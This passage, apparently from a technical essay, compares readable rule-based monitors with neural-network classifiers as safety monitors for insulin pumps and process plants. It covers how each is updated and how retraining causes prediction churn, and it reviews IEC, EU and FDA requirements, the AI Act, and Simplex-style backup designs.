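Take the patient from earlier who starts to exercise and becomes more sensitive to insulin. Suppose an engineer lowers β₆, the limit on insulin on board in rule 6, from 2 to 1.5 units, the target is 110 mg/dl, and rule 10 already requires the pump to stop below 70. The monitor's decision then changes only if:

- glucose is between 70 and 110 and falling,
- insulin on board is rising and between 1.5 and 2 units, and
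- the controller commands an increase.

With the new threshold, the monitor raises an alarm in cases where it didn't before. The update doesn't remove any alarms, so it can add false alarms but can't cause new misses. The engineer can estimate the number of added false alarms by searching the patient's stored records. If the past month contains 12 such cases and 2 of them led to a hazard, the new threshold would have added 10 false alarms.

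Changing the setpoint has wider effects, because the glucose target appears in eleven of the twelve rules. If a doctor raises the target from 110 to 120, a reading of 115 falls below it, and the monitor may block an increase in insulin that it used to allow. It will also allow a decrease that it used to block, even if glucose is rising and little insulin is on board. All the affected cases lie between 110 and 120, where the rules distinguish 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 situations, or 432 with the four commands. A program can compare the old and new decisions in every one. The learned thresholds should also be rechecked, because the fitting program chose β₆ from runs with glucose below 110, and a run at 115 may have ended in a hazard with less insulin on board.

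All the learned thresholds may be wrong for a new patient. Zhou and colleagues list three simulated patients for whom thresholds learned from other patients missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while thresholds fitted to each patient missed 0% to 2%. The rules stay the same, but someone has to refit the thresholds.

Switching to a new sensor may be equally easy with both kinds of monitor. If the sensor always reads 5 mg/dl too high, the engineer can subtract 5 before the reading reaches the monitor. If it reports every minute instead of every five, a program can pass on every fifth reading. Without that step, the LSTM from the 2021 study, which takes six readings covering half an hour, would receive only about six minutes of data. A noisier sensor is harder to handle. The engineer can calculate the rules' rates of change over a longer interval, but a network probably needs retraining.

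### What else changes when a network is retrained

An engineer would normally update a neural classifier for the patient's new insulin sensitivity by adding recent runs to the training data and training it again. Each weight in the network affects the output in many situations, and no single weight corresponds to a condition like "insulin on board between 1.5 and 2 units". A correction for one situation can therefore move the boundary between safe and unsafe in another.

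Prediction churn is the share of cases in which the old and new versions of a model give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates it with an old model that is right 90% of the time and a new one that is right 91% of the time. With these accuracies, churn can range from 1% to 19%. It is 1% if the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes one more case in a hundred, and 19% (10% + 9%) if the two models make their mistakes in entirely different cases.

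If a monitor has only two possible answers, every changed decision is either a correction or a new error, and therefore:

new errors = (churn − gain in accuracy) / 2

In the worst case above, this is (19 − 1) / 2 = 9% of all cases. Researchers call these new errors negative flips.

Updating a neural network classifier often changes many of its individual predictions, an effect called churn. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two copies of an image classifier trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were right for 78.3% of images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Even replacing an old network with a far more accurate one introduced errors on 3% of images.

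Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, used much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to classify molecules and materials. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the original training set with repeats allowed. Across nine datasets, the accuracy of two such networks differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. On one dataset, the networks disagreed on 16.1% of cases and their accuracy differed by 1.8 points. If the second network was the better one, it corrected the first network's errors on about 9% of cases and made new errors on about 7%.

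An insulin classifier would probably have less churn, because it has few inputs and far more training data. Its accuracy also limits churn. If two versions are each right 96% of the time, as the multilayer perceptron on Glucosym was in 2021, they can disagree in at most 8% of cases, and the update can introduce new errors in at most 4%. With one check every five minutes, though, 4% is about 12 decisions a day.

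Zhou and colleagues made one such change in the insulin experiments when they retrained the learned monitors to identify the type of hazard, which the rules already do. Each learned monitor's miss rate rose by at least 14.3%, and accuracy fell by 0.8% to 2.3%.

An engineer can also update a network without retraining it by changing the output level at which it raises an alarm. Lowering this level only adds alarms, just as lowering β₆ does. But with the network, the added alarms can come from any part of the input range, so the engineer has to run it on stored cases to find them.

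Some rule monitors can change unpredictably too. The twelve insulin rules keep their form when a program refits them, but GeCo, the plant detector described earlier, chooses its equations from a huge number of candidates. With a slightly different recording, an equation that uses other signals could fit best. An engineer could read the new equation but would have to check it from scratch.

### Limiting new errors

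One remedy is to penalize the new network during training whenever its outputs differ from the old network's. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that this is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. But the new network may also copy the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore made the penalty larger for examples the old network had classified correctly. The table shows their results from retraining the same type of network on two image collections.

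| Training method | New errors, ImageNet | Total errors, ImageNet | New errors, iNaturalist | Total errors, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.3% | 7.77% | 41.1% |
| More weight on examples the old network got right | 5.72% | 29.3% | 11.07% | 45.5% |
| Penalty for differing from the old network | 2.35% | 30.5% | 2.71% | 41.8% |
| Averages of several networks, old and new | 1.70% | 26.0% | 2.01% | 35.4% |

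The penalty removed almost two-thirds of the new errors with little loss of accuracy. It is less suitable when the patient has changed, because some of the old network's answers are out of date. The engineer would have to relabel the old examples first. Otherwise, the penalty would make the new network more likely to repeat decisions that are no longer safe.

Averaging several networks worked best but required about 16 times as many weights. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five networks trained on different samples reduced churn by 40% to 54%, while averaging networks trained on the same sample did not reliably reduce it when the next version used a different sample. Averaging also makes a safety monitor harder to verify, because five copies of the insulin classifier would have 1,920 units instead of 384.

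Regression tests can reveal new errors but don't prevent them. An engineer runs every new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) measures new errors as the share of such a set that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Comparing total scores is not enough. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same overall result, where one introduces one new error in ten cases and the other introduces three.

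If an update causes no new errors in 299 independent test cases, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that new errors affect less than 1% of such cases. This holds only if the engineer hasn't used those cases to choose between versions. If the engineer retrained the monitor ten times before it passed, the result is much weaker evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

The engineer can also repeat the verification on the new network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) saves time by starting the new proof from the case splits that worked for the old network, provided that both have the same architecture. The verifier still has to prove every case for the new weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies when the network stays the same but the property changes, as it would if a doctor moved the glucose target. For a network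 as small as the insulin classifier, a proof from scratch may take only minutes. A proof rules out new errors wherever a stated property applies, but the engineer still has to test the rest of the input range.

### Moving an insulin algorithm to another language

The best evidence that readable software can be hard to update comes from Trio, an open-source app that controls insulin pumps. Its dosing algorithm, oref, consists of readable formulas and if-then conditions. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes how Screven, Zhu and colleagues moved oref from JavaScript to Swift and fixed bugs along the way.

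Fixing a bug in an insulin pump's software can harm patients, because they adjust their settings to the way the pump behaves. If the software underestimates the effect of insulin, patients compensate by changing their sensitivity setting. Once the bug is fixed, the same setting gives them too much insulin.

Screven and colleagues therefore treated three kinds of bug differently. They fixed factual bugs, such as a wrong total for insulin on board, immediately. They mostly left bugs in heuristic parts, such as the estimate of a patient's insulin sensitivity, to be corrected gradually later. For computational differences, which come from rounding, they used exact decimal arithmetic almost everywhere.

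Rounding matters because, at some points, a tiny change in the algorithm's input can cause a large change in its output. One step keeps the pump's current rate if the new rate is within 20% of it. If the current rate is 3 units an hour and the new one is 3.6, the pump should stay at 3, because the upper limit is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. But JavaScript calculates 3 × 1.2 as 3.5999999999999996, so the new rate is just over the limit and the pump switches to 3.6. The researchers observed differences of 20% or more between the results of mathematically identical calculations.

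They looked for such differences by running both versions side by side on the phones of eight Trio users between March and December 2025. The new version did not affect the doses.

| Part of the algorithm | Runs | Runs with different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin on board | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
| Insulin sensitivity | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |
| Meal absorption | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |
| Dose | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |

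One of eight bugs in the insulin-on-board calculation caused 99.7% of the differences in that calculation. Because of this bug, the old version sometimes dropped a pump record and used the pump's scheduled rate instead. In one case the dropped record was a command to stop insulin, so the old version counted insulin the patient never received. This distorted its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity over the following hours, and in a simulation the old version eventually gave an extra half unit of insulin.

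In another case, a jump magnified a small error. A bug slightly changed the insulin-on-board values, which shifted a number in the meal forecast by less than 1 mg/dl. This shift caused the old and new versions to base their forecasts on different points in the recent data. One predicted a glucose of 140 mg/dl and the other 223 mg/dl, and the old version gave a larger dose for a meal whose effect was already fading.

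Such cases had little effect on average. The researchers simulated 30 patients, after adjusting some patients' settings to suit the old version. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dl 84.9% of the time with either version. They also compared the two glucose curves on the Parkes error grid, a chart that sorts differences between glucose values by clinical importance. Their criterion for clinical equivalence was that at least 99% of the pairs fall into the two lowest-risk zones, and the versions met it. Simulations that started from the 200 largest differences in the users' data and ran for 24 hours also met it. But the criterion allows 1% of values, or about 14 minutes a day, to differ more seriously, and an average over many patients could hide a much longer problem in one of them.

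The new version of the readable algorithm changed its outputs far less often than the retrained networks did. This comparison is biased in favor of the readable algorithm, because the researchers meant the new version to behave like the old one, while ordinary retraining does nothing to preserve a network's earlier answers. The readable algorithm's clearer advantage is that the researchers could trace differences to particular bugs and test the fixes one at a time.

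The twelve-rule monitor is much less prone to this kind of chain reaction than oref, which is a dosing algorithm. Each rule's result jumps at its thresholds, but no rule's result feeds into another rule. A small error in insulin on board can change a decision only when the value is close to a threshold or is changing so little that the error makes it seem to rise when it is falling or steady.

However, the monitor depends on the estimate of insulin on board. All eight bugs in that calculation are also in OpenAPS, the controller from the Glucosym experiments. Suppose a monitor uses the same calculation, and a bug makes the estimate half a unit too high in the runs from which the program sets the threshold β₆ at 2 units. After someone fixes the bug, the estimate for the same dangerous situation is 1.5 units, so rule 6 no longer applies and the monitor misses hazards it used to catch, even though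 its rules haven't changed.

### Twelve rules or 6,000

Learning to maintain a large rule list can take months, as it did with XCON, a program that the computer manufacturer DEC used to check and complete customers' orders. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the first version, delivered in 1980, had about 750 rules. DEC's engineers took about a year to learn to maintain it, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University. The company later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for people who would maintain such systems. By then XCON had 2,500 rules and worked far better than the original.

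*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that DEC's rule-based system XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

A rule may be easy to read even when its purpose is unclear. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor attribute much of the trouble with large rule systems to rules whose function nobody has specified properly. Possible conflicts between rules add to the problem, since 12 rules form 66 pairs and 6,200 rules form about 19 million.

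Organising rules well can make them easier to update. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, note that XCON's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules for specialists. Wright and colleagues' own system for telephone equipment stored product descriptions in a language that automatically detected many contradictions. Some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's, but the developers found updates manageable.

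The XCON accounts suggest that a list of about 1,000 rules needs trained staff and that one of 6,000 can be a serious burden to maintain. They don't show at what size a neural network becomes easier to update, because DEC had no network doing the same job. The number of rules is also only a rough guide to the difficulty of maintenance, since thousands of independent range checks on separate sensors would be much easier to maintain than XCON's interlocking rules. The insulin monitor, with twelve rules and one known possible conflict, is far below this range, but the thousands of rules that some programs extract from plant data are within it.

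### Who notices that a threshold is out of date?

A rule can become wrong without any change to its code. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. One of them warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the infection. In April 2023, dismissals of this alert rose sharply. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the hospital's policy had changed and no longer required everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. A panel of more than thirty experts didn't know the alert, and the researchers found the problem only because they plotted how often each alert appeared over time.

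Missed alarms are harder to notice than excess alarms because they leave no trace in the alarm log. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which hospital alerts either appeared when they shouldn't have or failed to appear. A common cause was a wrong entry in a list of ways to take a drug. For an insulin monitor, a program can look for misses afterwards by searching the glucose records for hazards that had no earlier alarm. This works for both rules and networks, as long as the sensor readings are accurate.

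Simple formulas also go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At first it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the real rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the real rate was 2.8%. In another study, researchers trained several types of model, including logistic regression and neural networks, to predict kidney injury in American hospitals. Over nine years, all of them increasingly overestimated the risk, although they still ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

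Evidence is mixed on which type of model stays accurate longer. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed accurate over time while more complex models became less accurate. But it also cites a study in which logistic regression was very inaccurate. Another review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, concludes that using few inputs and adjusting a model to each hospital matter more than a complex architecture.

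When Zhou and colleagues tested the monitors on insulin simulations without injected faults, the F1 scores of the learned monitors fell by at least 48.9%, compared with 3.9% for the rules. The gap may partly reflect the networks' higher false alarm rates, because hazards are probably rarer in these runs and frequent false alarms lower F1 more when hazards are rare.

Once someone notices the problem, the simplest repair is recalibration, which adjusts one or two numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that refitting a whole model on only new data, which is often scarce, risks overfitting. Refitting one threshold needs less data than retraining a network, but that data must still include hazards. A patient with one hazard a week would take more than a year to produce the 59 runs that support a miss rate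 below 5% for one threshold, and the patient might have changed again by then.

Zhou and colleagues expect refitting to need several days of data from simulation or from the patient's pump. A few days of real use would rarely contain enough hazards to set a threshold directly.

The engineer must also decide which old runs to delete. The threshold β₆ must be low enough to catch every hazardous run in the data. If the patient becomes less sensitive to insulin, the old runs keep the threshold low, and false alarms continue no matter how many new runs the engineer adds. If the patient becomes more sensitive, a single new hazardous run can lower the threshold, but a good monitor makes such runs rare. When an alarm leads the patient to suspend insulin and no hazard follows, the record looks the same as a false alarm. An engineer who refits either kind of monitor to such records could conclude that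 the alarm was unnecessary and remove the protection that prevented the hazard.

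## What do safety standards and regulators accept?

The main international standards and the EU and US rules for plants, machines and insulin pumps require evidence that a monitor is safe enough, but they don't require it to be readable. This evidence is usually easier to produce for a few rules than for a neural network. The plant standards don't yet include a complete way to certify a neural network in a safety function, while the FDA has authorised medical devices that contain neural networks. A learned threshold can mostly count as an ordinary parameter if engineers check it and then leave it fixed, but its status under the EU's AI Act is unclear.

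### Plant trips and safety integrity levels

Process plants have used a simple rule monitor, called a safety instrumented system, for decades. It has its own sensor, logic and valve or switch, and it shuts down, or trips, equipment when a reading passes a set value. On the water tank described earlier, it could close a separate inlet valve as soon as the level passes 885 millimetres, whatever the ordinary controller is doing.

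Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern such systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Under IEC 61511, the trip should be separate enough from the controller that one fault doesn't disable both. The current parts of IEC 61511 date from 2016 to 2020 (IEC, 2026).

Both standards grade a safety function by how often it may fail when it is needed. Suppose the tank would overflow once in 10 years without a trip, and the operator can accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail in at most one in 500 demands (0.2%), which puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The table gives the limits for functions that act no more than about once a year.

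| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure that support the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

I calculated the last column, which isn't in the standards, from the earlier formula for miss rates, assuming 95% confidence and independent tests. For software, tests are only part of the evidence. Software faults are design mistakes that recur whenever the same conditions do, unlike the random failure of a worn valve. IEC 61508 therefore also recommends methods for developing and checking software, with stricter ones at higher levels.

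The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, and the valve often matters more than the logic. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months. The valve is then stuck 1% of the time, which is five times the limit for the tank's entire trip. Even testing every ten weeks would only cut this to 0.2%, leaving almost nothing for the sensor and logic, whether the logic is a rule or a neural network.

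The definition of failure favours rules. A trip that closes the valve at 885 millimetres, as specified, has not failed, even if 885 is the wrong number. Engineers deal with that mistake separately, through validation. A neural classifier usually has no such specification, so engineers can't separate failures to meet the specification from mistakes in it, and they have to justify the whole miss rate. If every hazardous moment counted as a demand, a 2% miss rate would reach only SIL 1. For insulin pumps, the SIL rating is only a comparison, because they follow medical standards instead.

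### Artificial intelligence in the plant standards

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and hardly deals with AI. One of its tables lists AI as a way to correct faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A manufacturer can still use AI for this purpose but would have to justify the exception.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers the subject in much more detail. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It contains guidance, not requirements, and divides AI technology into three classes:

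- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but additional methods, such as further verification and testing, can make up the difference.
- Class III: engineers know of no methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The class depends on what engineers can check, not on whether a program learned from data. If they analyse and verify the learned parameters after training, they may be able to treat the model as class I. The threshold β₆ is a good candidate because it is a single number, in units of insulin, that a doctor can judge. But the parameters of neural networks are often "too complex to be understood, analysed and verified". A network as small as the pancreas classifier might still qualify for class II, since a verifier can probably prove stated properties of it.

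A readable form doesn't guarantee class I. TR 5469 includes a warning that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand.

The report also grades how a system uses AI. A neural classifier that trips the plant by itself is at level A1, the most direct use. If it only warns operators early and a separate trip stays in place, it may be at level C, where AI can change how often the trip has to act but isn't part of the trip. Suppose a trip has to act once a year and fails one time in 100, so it fails about once a century. If early warnings halve how often it has to act, it fails about once in 200 years. But the plant has to be acceptably safe without the warnings.

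A program that fits thresholds during development belongs at level B, which covers development tools. At levels A to C, all learning has to end before the system goes into use. A monitor that refits its thresholds while running is therefore acceptable only at level D, where it cannot affect the safety function.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will make these classes part of the standard. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, covers class I software without further conditions and class II software only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software. The new software part also adds requirements on regression testing (IEC, 2026). Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), but the edition is not yet out. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*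 gives early 2027 as the expected date.

TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, it covers requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A maker who wants to certify a class II network by this route needs both TS 22440 and the new edition of IEC 61508.

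The draft lets engineers skip some requirements for low-complexity systems, which are those whose behaviour under every fault can be worked out completely. A float switch that cuts the power to a pump through a relay would probably qualify, but a rule monitor running on a microprocessor probably wouldn't, even if its rules are short.

### Safety components that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers machines such as robots and presses, and the safety components sold for them. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the automation company Pilz (2023). The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six high-risk categories that an independent body must always assess, including safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" because of machine learning. Makers of many other safety components can do the assessment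 themselves if they follow the EU's official standards.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it includes networks that no longer learn, because their complex behaviour evolved during training. This is a private opinion, and the term more naturally refers to components that keep changing after they are sold.

On the natural reading, the compulsory independent assessment would apply to a readable monitor that used machine learning to refit β₆ every night, but not to a neural classifier with fixed weights. Even on the consultancy's reading, it is doubtful that the assessment would apply to a single fixed threshold, which has none of the complex boundaries that the argument relies on.

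The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires makers to keep self-evolving control systems within a defined task and range of movement. The systems must record data on safety decisions, and makers must be able to correct the machine at any time. None of these rules requires the decision process to be readable.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's own requirements don't apply. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that machinery makers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

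### Automated insulin dosing in the United States

In December 2019 the FDA created a category for programs that calculate insulin doses and send them to a pump. It put them in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with special controls that every such device has to meet. Among other things, the maker must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and situations,
- a study showing that patients can use the device safely,
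- evidence that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails, and
- an analysis that links every hazard to a tested safeguard.

These controls apply to both readable and unreadable algorithms. A rule list makes the hazard analysis easier, because each of the twelve rules already specifies the hazard it guards against. For a neural classifier, the maker would have to link each hazard to tests or proofs about the whole network. Both require clinical data, and the simulations behind the twelve rules would not be enough.

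Even a plain threshold device has to meet the special controls. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for devices that suspend and resume insulin at "specified thresholds", much as rule 10 would, but these devices come under the same regulation as full dosing controllers. The regulation also covers Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, a program that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. The FDA cleared it on 3 February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

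That letter is named after the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Innolitics, a company that publishes summaries of FDA clearances, describes a submission in the same category. The maker compared its controller with Control-IQ, an existing product, showed that it met the special controls, and ran a clinical study. This procedure favours designs that resemble existing products, which are not necessarily simple. A maker with a neural controller would have to show that the new technology raises no different questions of safety, or use another procedure.

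Simple rules also help makers meet particular requirements. Innolitics reports that after 20 minutes without a sensor reading, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the patient's preprogrammed rate of insulin. An assessor can test that limit directly. The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm again on 3 December 2025.

The FDA can clear an algorithm whose parameters change during use. In May 2023 it cleared dosing software for the iLet pump that starts with only the patient's weight and then adapts its doses to the patient's glucose readings. TR 5469 would rule out such learning during use for a safety function in a plant.

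### Neural networks with FDA authorisation

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In the main study supporting the decision, which had 900 patients, IDx-DR found 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. The FDA therefore accepted a miss rate of about one in eight and a false alarm rate of about one in ten.

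Those rates would be far too high for an insulin monitor that made a decision every five minutes. A patient whose eye disease is missed can have another photograph taken a year later, usually before losing much sight, but a missed insulin overdose can cause a seizure within hours. IDx-DR shows that the FDA accepts opaque models when a clinical study supports them, but not how good the evidence would have to be for a network that stops or starts a pump. None of the insulin devices described here provides a precedent.

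The Hypotension Prediction Index, which the FDA also authorised in 2018, falls between simple rules and neural networks. It is a weighted sum, but few doctors could check it by hand.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get a set of future changes approved together with the original device. Updates covered by the plan then don't need separate submissions (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

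The plan's three parts describe the changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. For the pancreas classifier, the plan might allow retraining on new patients' data but not new inputs or a new purpose. It would specify where the data come from and which test cases stay separate from the training data. It would also set the highest acceptable miss and false alarm rates and limit the new errors an update may introduce. If a retrained version exceeded any of these limits, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

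Caption Guidance, an early example, uses deep learning to show medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get a good image of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes to the software. A poor update could lead to poor images, but a person still holds the probe and can see the result, so this is a much easier case than a monitor that controls insulin.

A rule monitor may not need such a plan for its thresholds. If the original submission shows that β₆ is safe between 1 and 4 units, a doctor could set it for each patient within that range, as doctors already do with other pump settings. Setting it to 5 units would be a change to the device. A maker can't give a safe range for each of a network's 32,768 weights, so it has to define a safe update by the retraining procedure and the tests.

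The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on AI in device software. It published a draft on 7 January 2025 that covers how to manage such software throughout its life and what to include in a submission. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026, and an FDA agenda lists the final version among its lower-priority topics. Even the final version would not be binding, but device makers usually follow FDA guidance because it shows what reviewers expect.

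### Medical devices under the AI Act

Medical devices, unlike machinery, stayed fully under the AI Act in July 2026. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment. Automatic insulin pumps need this assessment in Europe. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only convenience or efficiency. A safety monitor clearly still qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

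The requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, two years later than the general date in the original law. They add to the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. A manufacturer that puts a model on the market before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

It may be unclear whether retraining a network changes its design. For systems that keep learning, the AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's plan. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

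The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) criticises the decision to leave medical devices under both laws. It estimates that avoiding a double assessment saves a typical smaller machinery manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE's members would benefit from lighter rules, so the figure is probably high. The amendment does offer medical companies some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip AI Act requirements because another law already gives equivalent protection.

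### Is a learned threshold AI?

The answer differs between the texts, and the table gives the most likely reading of each.

| Monitor | TR 5469 | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with thresholds set by an expert | Class I | Ordinary component | Probably not AI |
| Rules with learned, fixed thresholds | Class I if engineers can verify them | Probably an ordinary component | Unclear |
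| Rules that refit their thresholds in use | Not acceptable in a safety function | Self-evolving if they use machine learning | Probably AI |
| Neural classifier with fixed weights | Usually class II or III | Disputed | AI |

The AI Act is the hardest to apply. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its introduction excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. People wrote the conditions in the twelve-rule monitor, but a program chose the numbers, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply.

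Guidelines that the Commission issued in February 2025 also exclude some very simple statistical methods, such as predicting a value from a past average. This exclusion probably covers the MinMax detector, which only records the lowest and highest value of each signal. It is less clear whether it covers the twelve rules, because a program finds their thresholds by minimising a loss function.

A monitor can fall under the Act even if its rules are readable. The July 2026 amendment added a list of AI types for the bodies that assess these systems, and the list includes expert systems, which typically consist of readable rules.

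Under the amended Act, a maker who trains a high-risk system on data must meet quality criteria for the training, validation and test data. If the system involves no training, the criteria cover only the test data. If an authority decides that the twelve rules are AI, the fault-injection runs used to fit β₆ would probably have to meet these criteria, while an expert's choice of 2 units would not.

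### Does any rule require a readable monitor?

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. Its transparency article requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. But its article on human oversight mentions interpretation tools, so a neural classifier with a suitable explanation display could comply. Such a display could mislead users, since attribution methods often ranked the wrong sensor first in the results from the water and chemical plants.

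TR 5469 distinguishes transparency, which means access to a system's internal workings, from explainability, which means that people can understand the main reasons for a result. According to TR 5469, makers can often achieve enough explainability without much transparency, but a clear and coherent explanation can still be inaccurate or incomplete.

In her 2019 paper, Rudin suggested banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. None of these standards and laws contains such a rule, so a maker whose neural classifier meets the requirements doesn't have to show that twelve rules would have done worse.

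## Can rules and neural networks be combined?

Engineers can put rules around a neural controller, use rules to train a network, use a network to filter out a rule's false alarms, or copy a network into readable rules. In one simulation study, combining the two prevented 92.8% of hazards, while rules alone and a similar network without the rules each prevented about half. Rules around a neural controller protect only against the hazards they cover, and only if the backup action is safe. Stopping insulin, for example, is safe only for a time.

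### A simple backup for a complex controller

The Simplex architecture has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches to the backup when a command looks dangerous. The three readable insulin conditions that Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote are an example of a decision module. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to cover such designs.

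The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call a state recoverable if the backup can still do so, and illustrate this with a small rover whose backup brakes. A rover with speed v and braking power a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 0.2 metres at its top speed of 0.8 metres a second and a braking power of 1.6. It must also stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, plus a centimetre for what its sensors may miss. At top speed, the decision module therefore brakes if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. At half speed, the limit is 0.26 metres.

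An insulin pump has no brakes, and its strongest protection against low glucose is to stop. Suppose each unit of insulin on board eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 20 mg/dl, and nothing raises it. At a glucose of 140 with 3.5 units on board, glucose will fall to 70 even if the pump stops now. One more unit would take it to 50. The twelve rules wouldn't block that unit, because none of them forbids increasing insulin when glucose is above target. A decision module that checks for recoverable states would block it with a rule that is just as readable:

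glucose − 20 × (insulin on board + next dose) ≥ 70

This version is too cautious because the body keeps releasing its own glucose. A realistic version needs a model of the patient, and the accuracy of that model limits the protection.

Phan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated artificial pancreas. They deliberately trained a neural controller badly, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs on its own. They then ran it with a backup that turned the pump off. Whenever the backup was in control, a program retrained the network and penalised the commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The retrained network passed all 1,000 test runs on its own.

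In this design, the safety proof depends only on the decision module and the backup, so an engineer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Errors introduced by retraining may worsen glucose control or trigger the backup more often, but they can't cause the hazard that the proof rules out.

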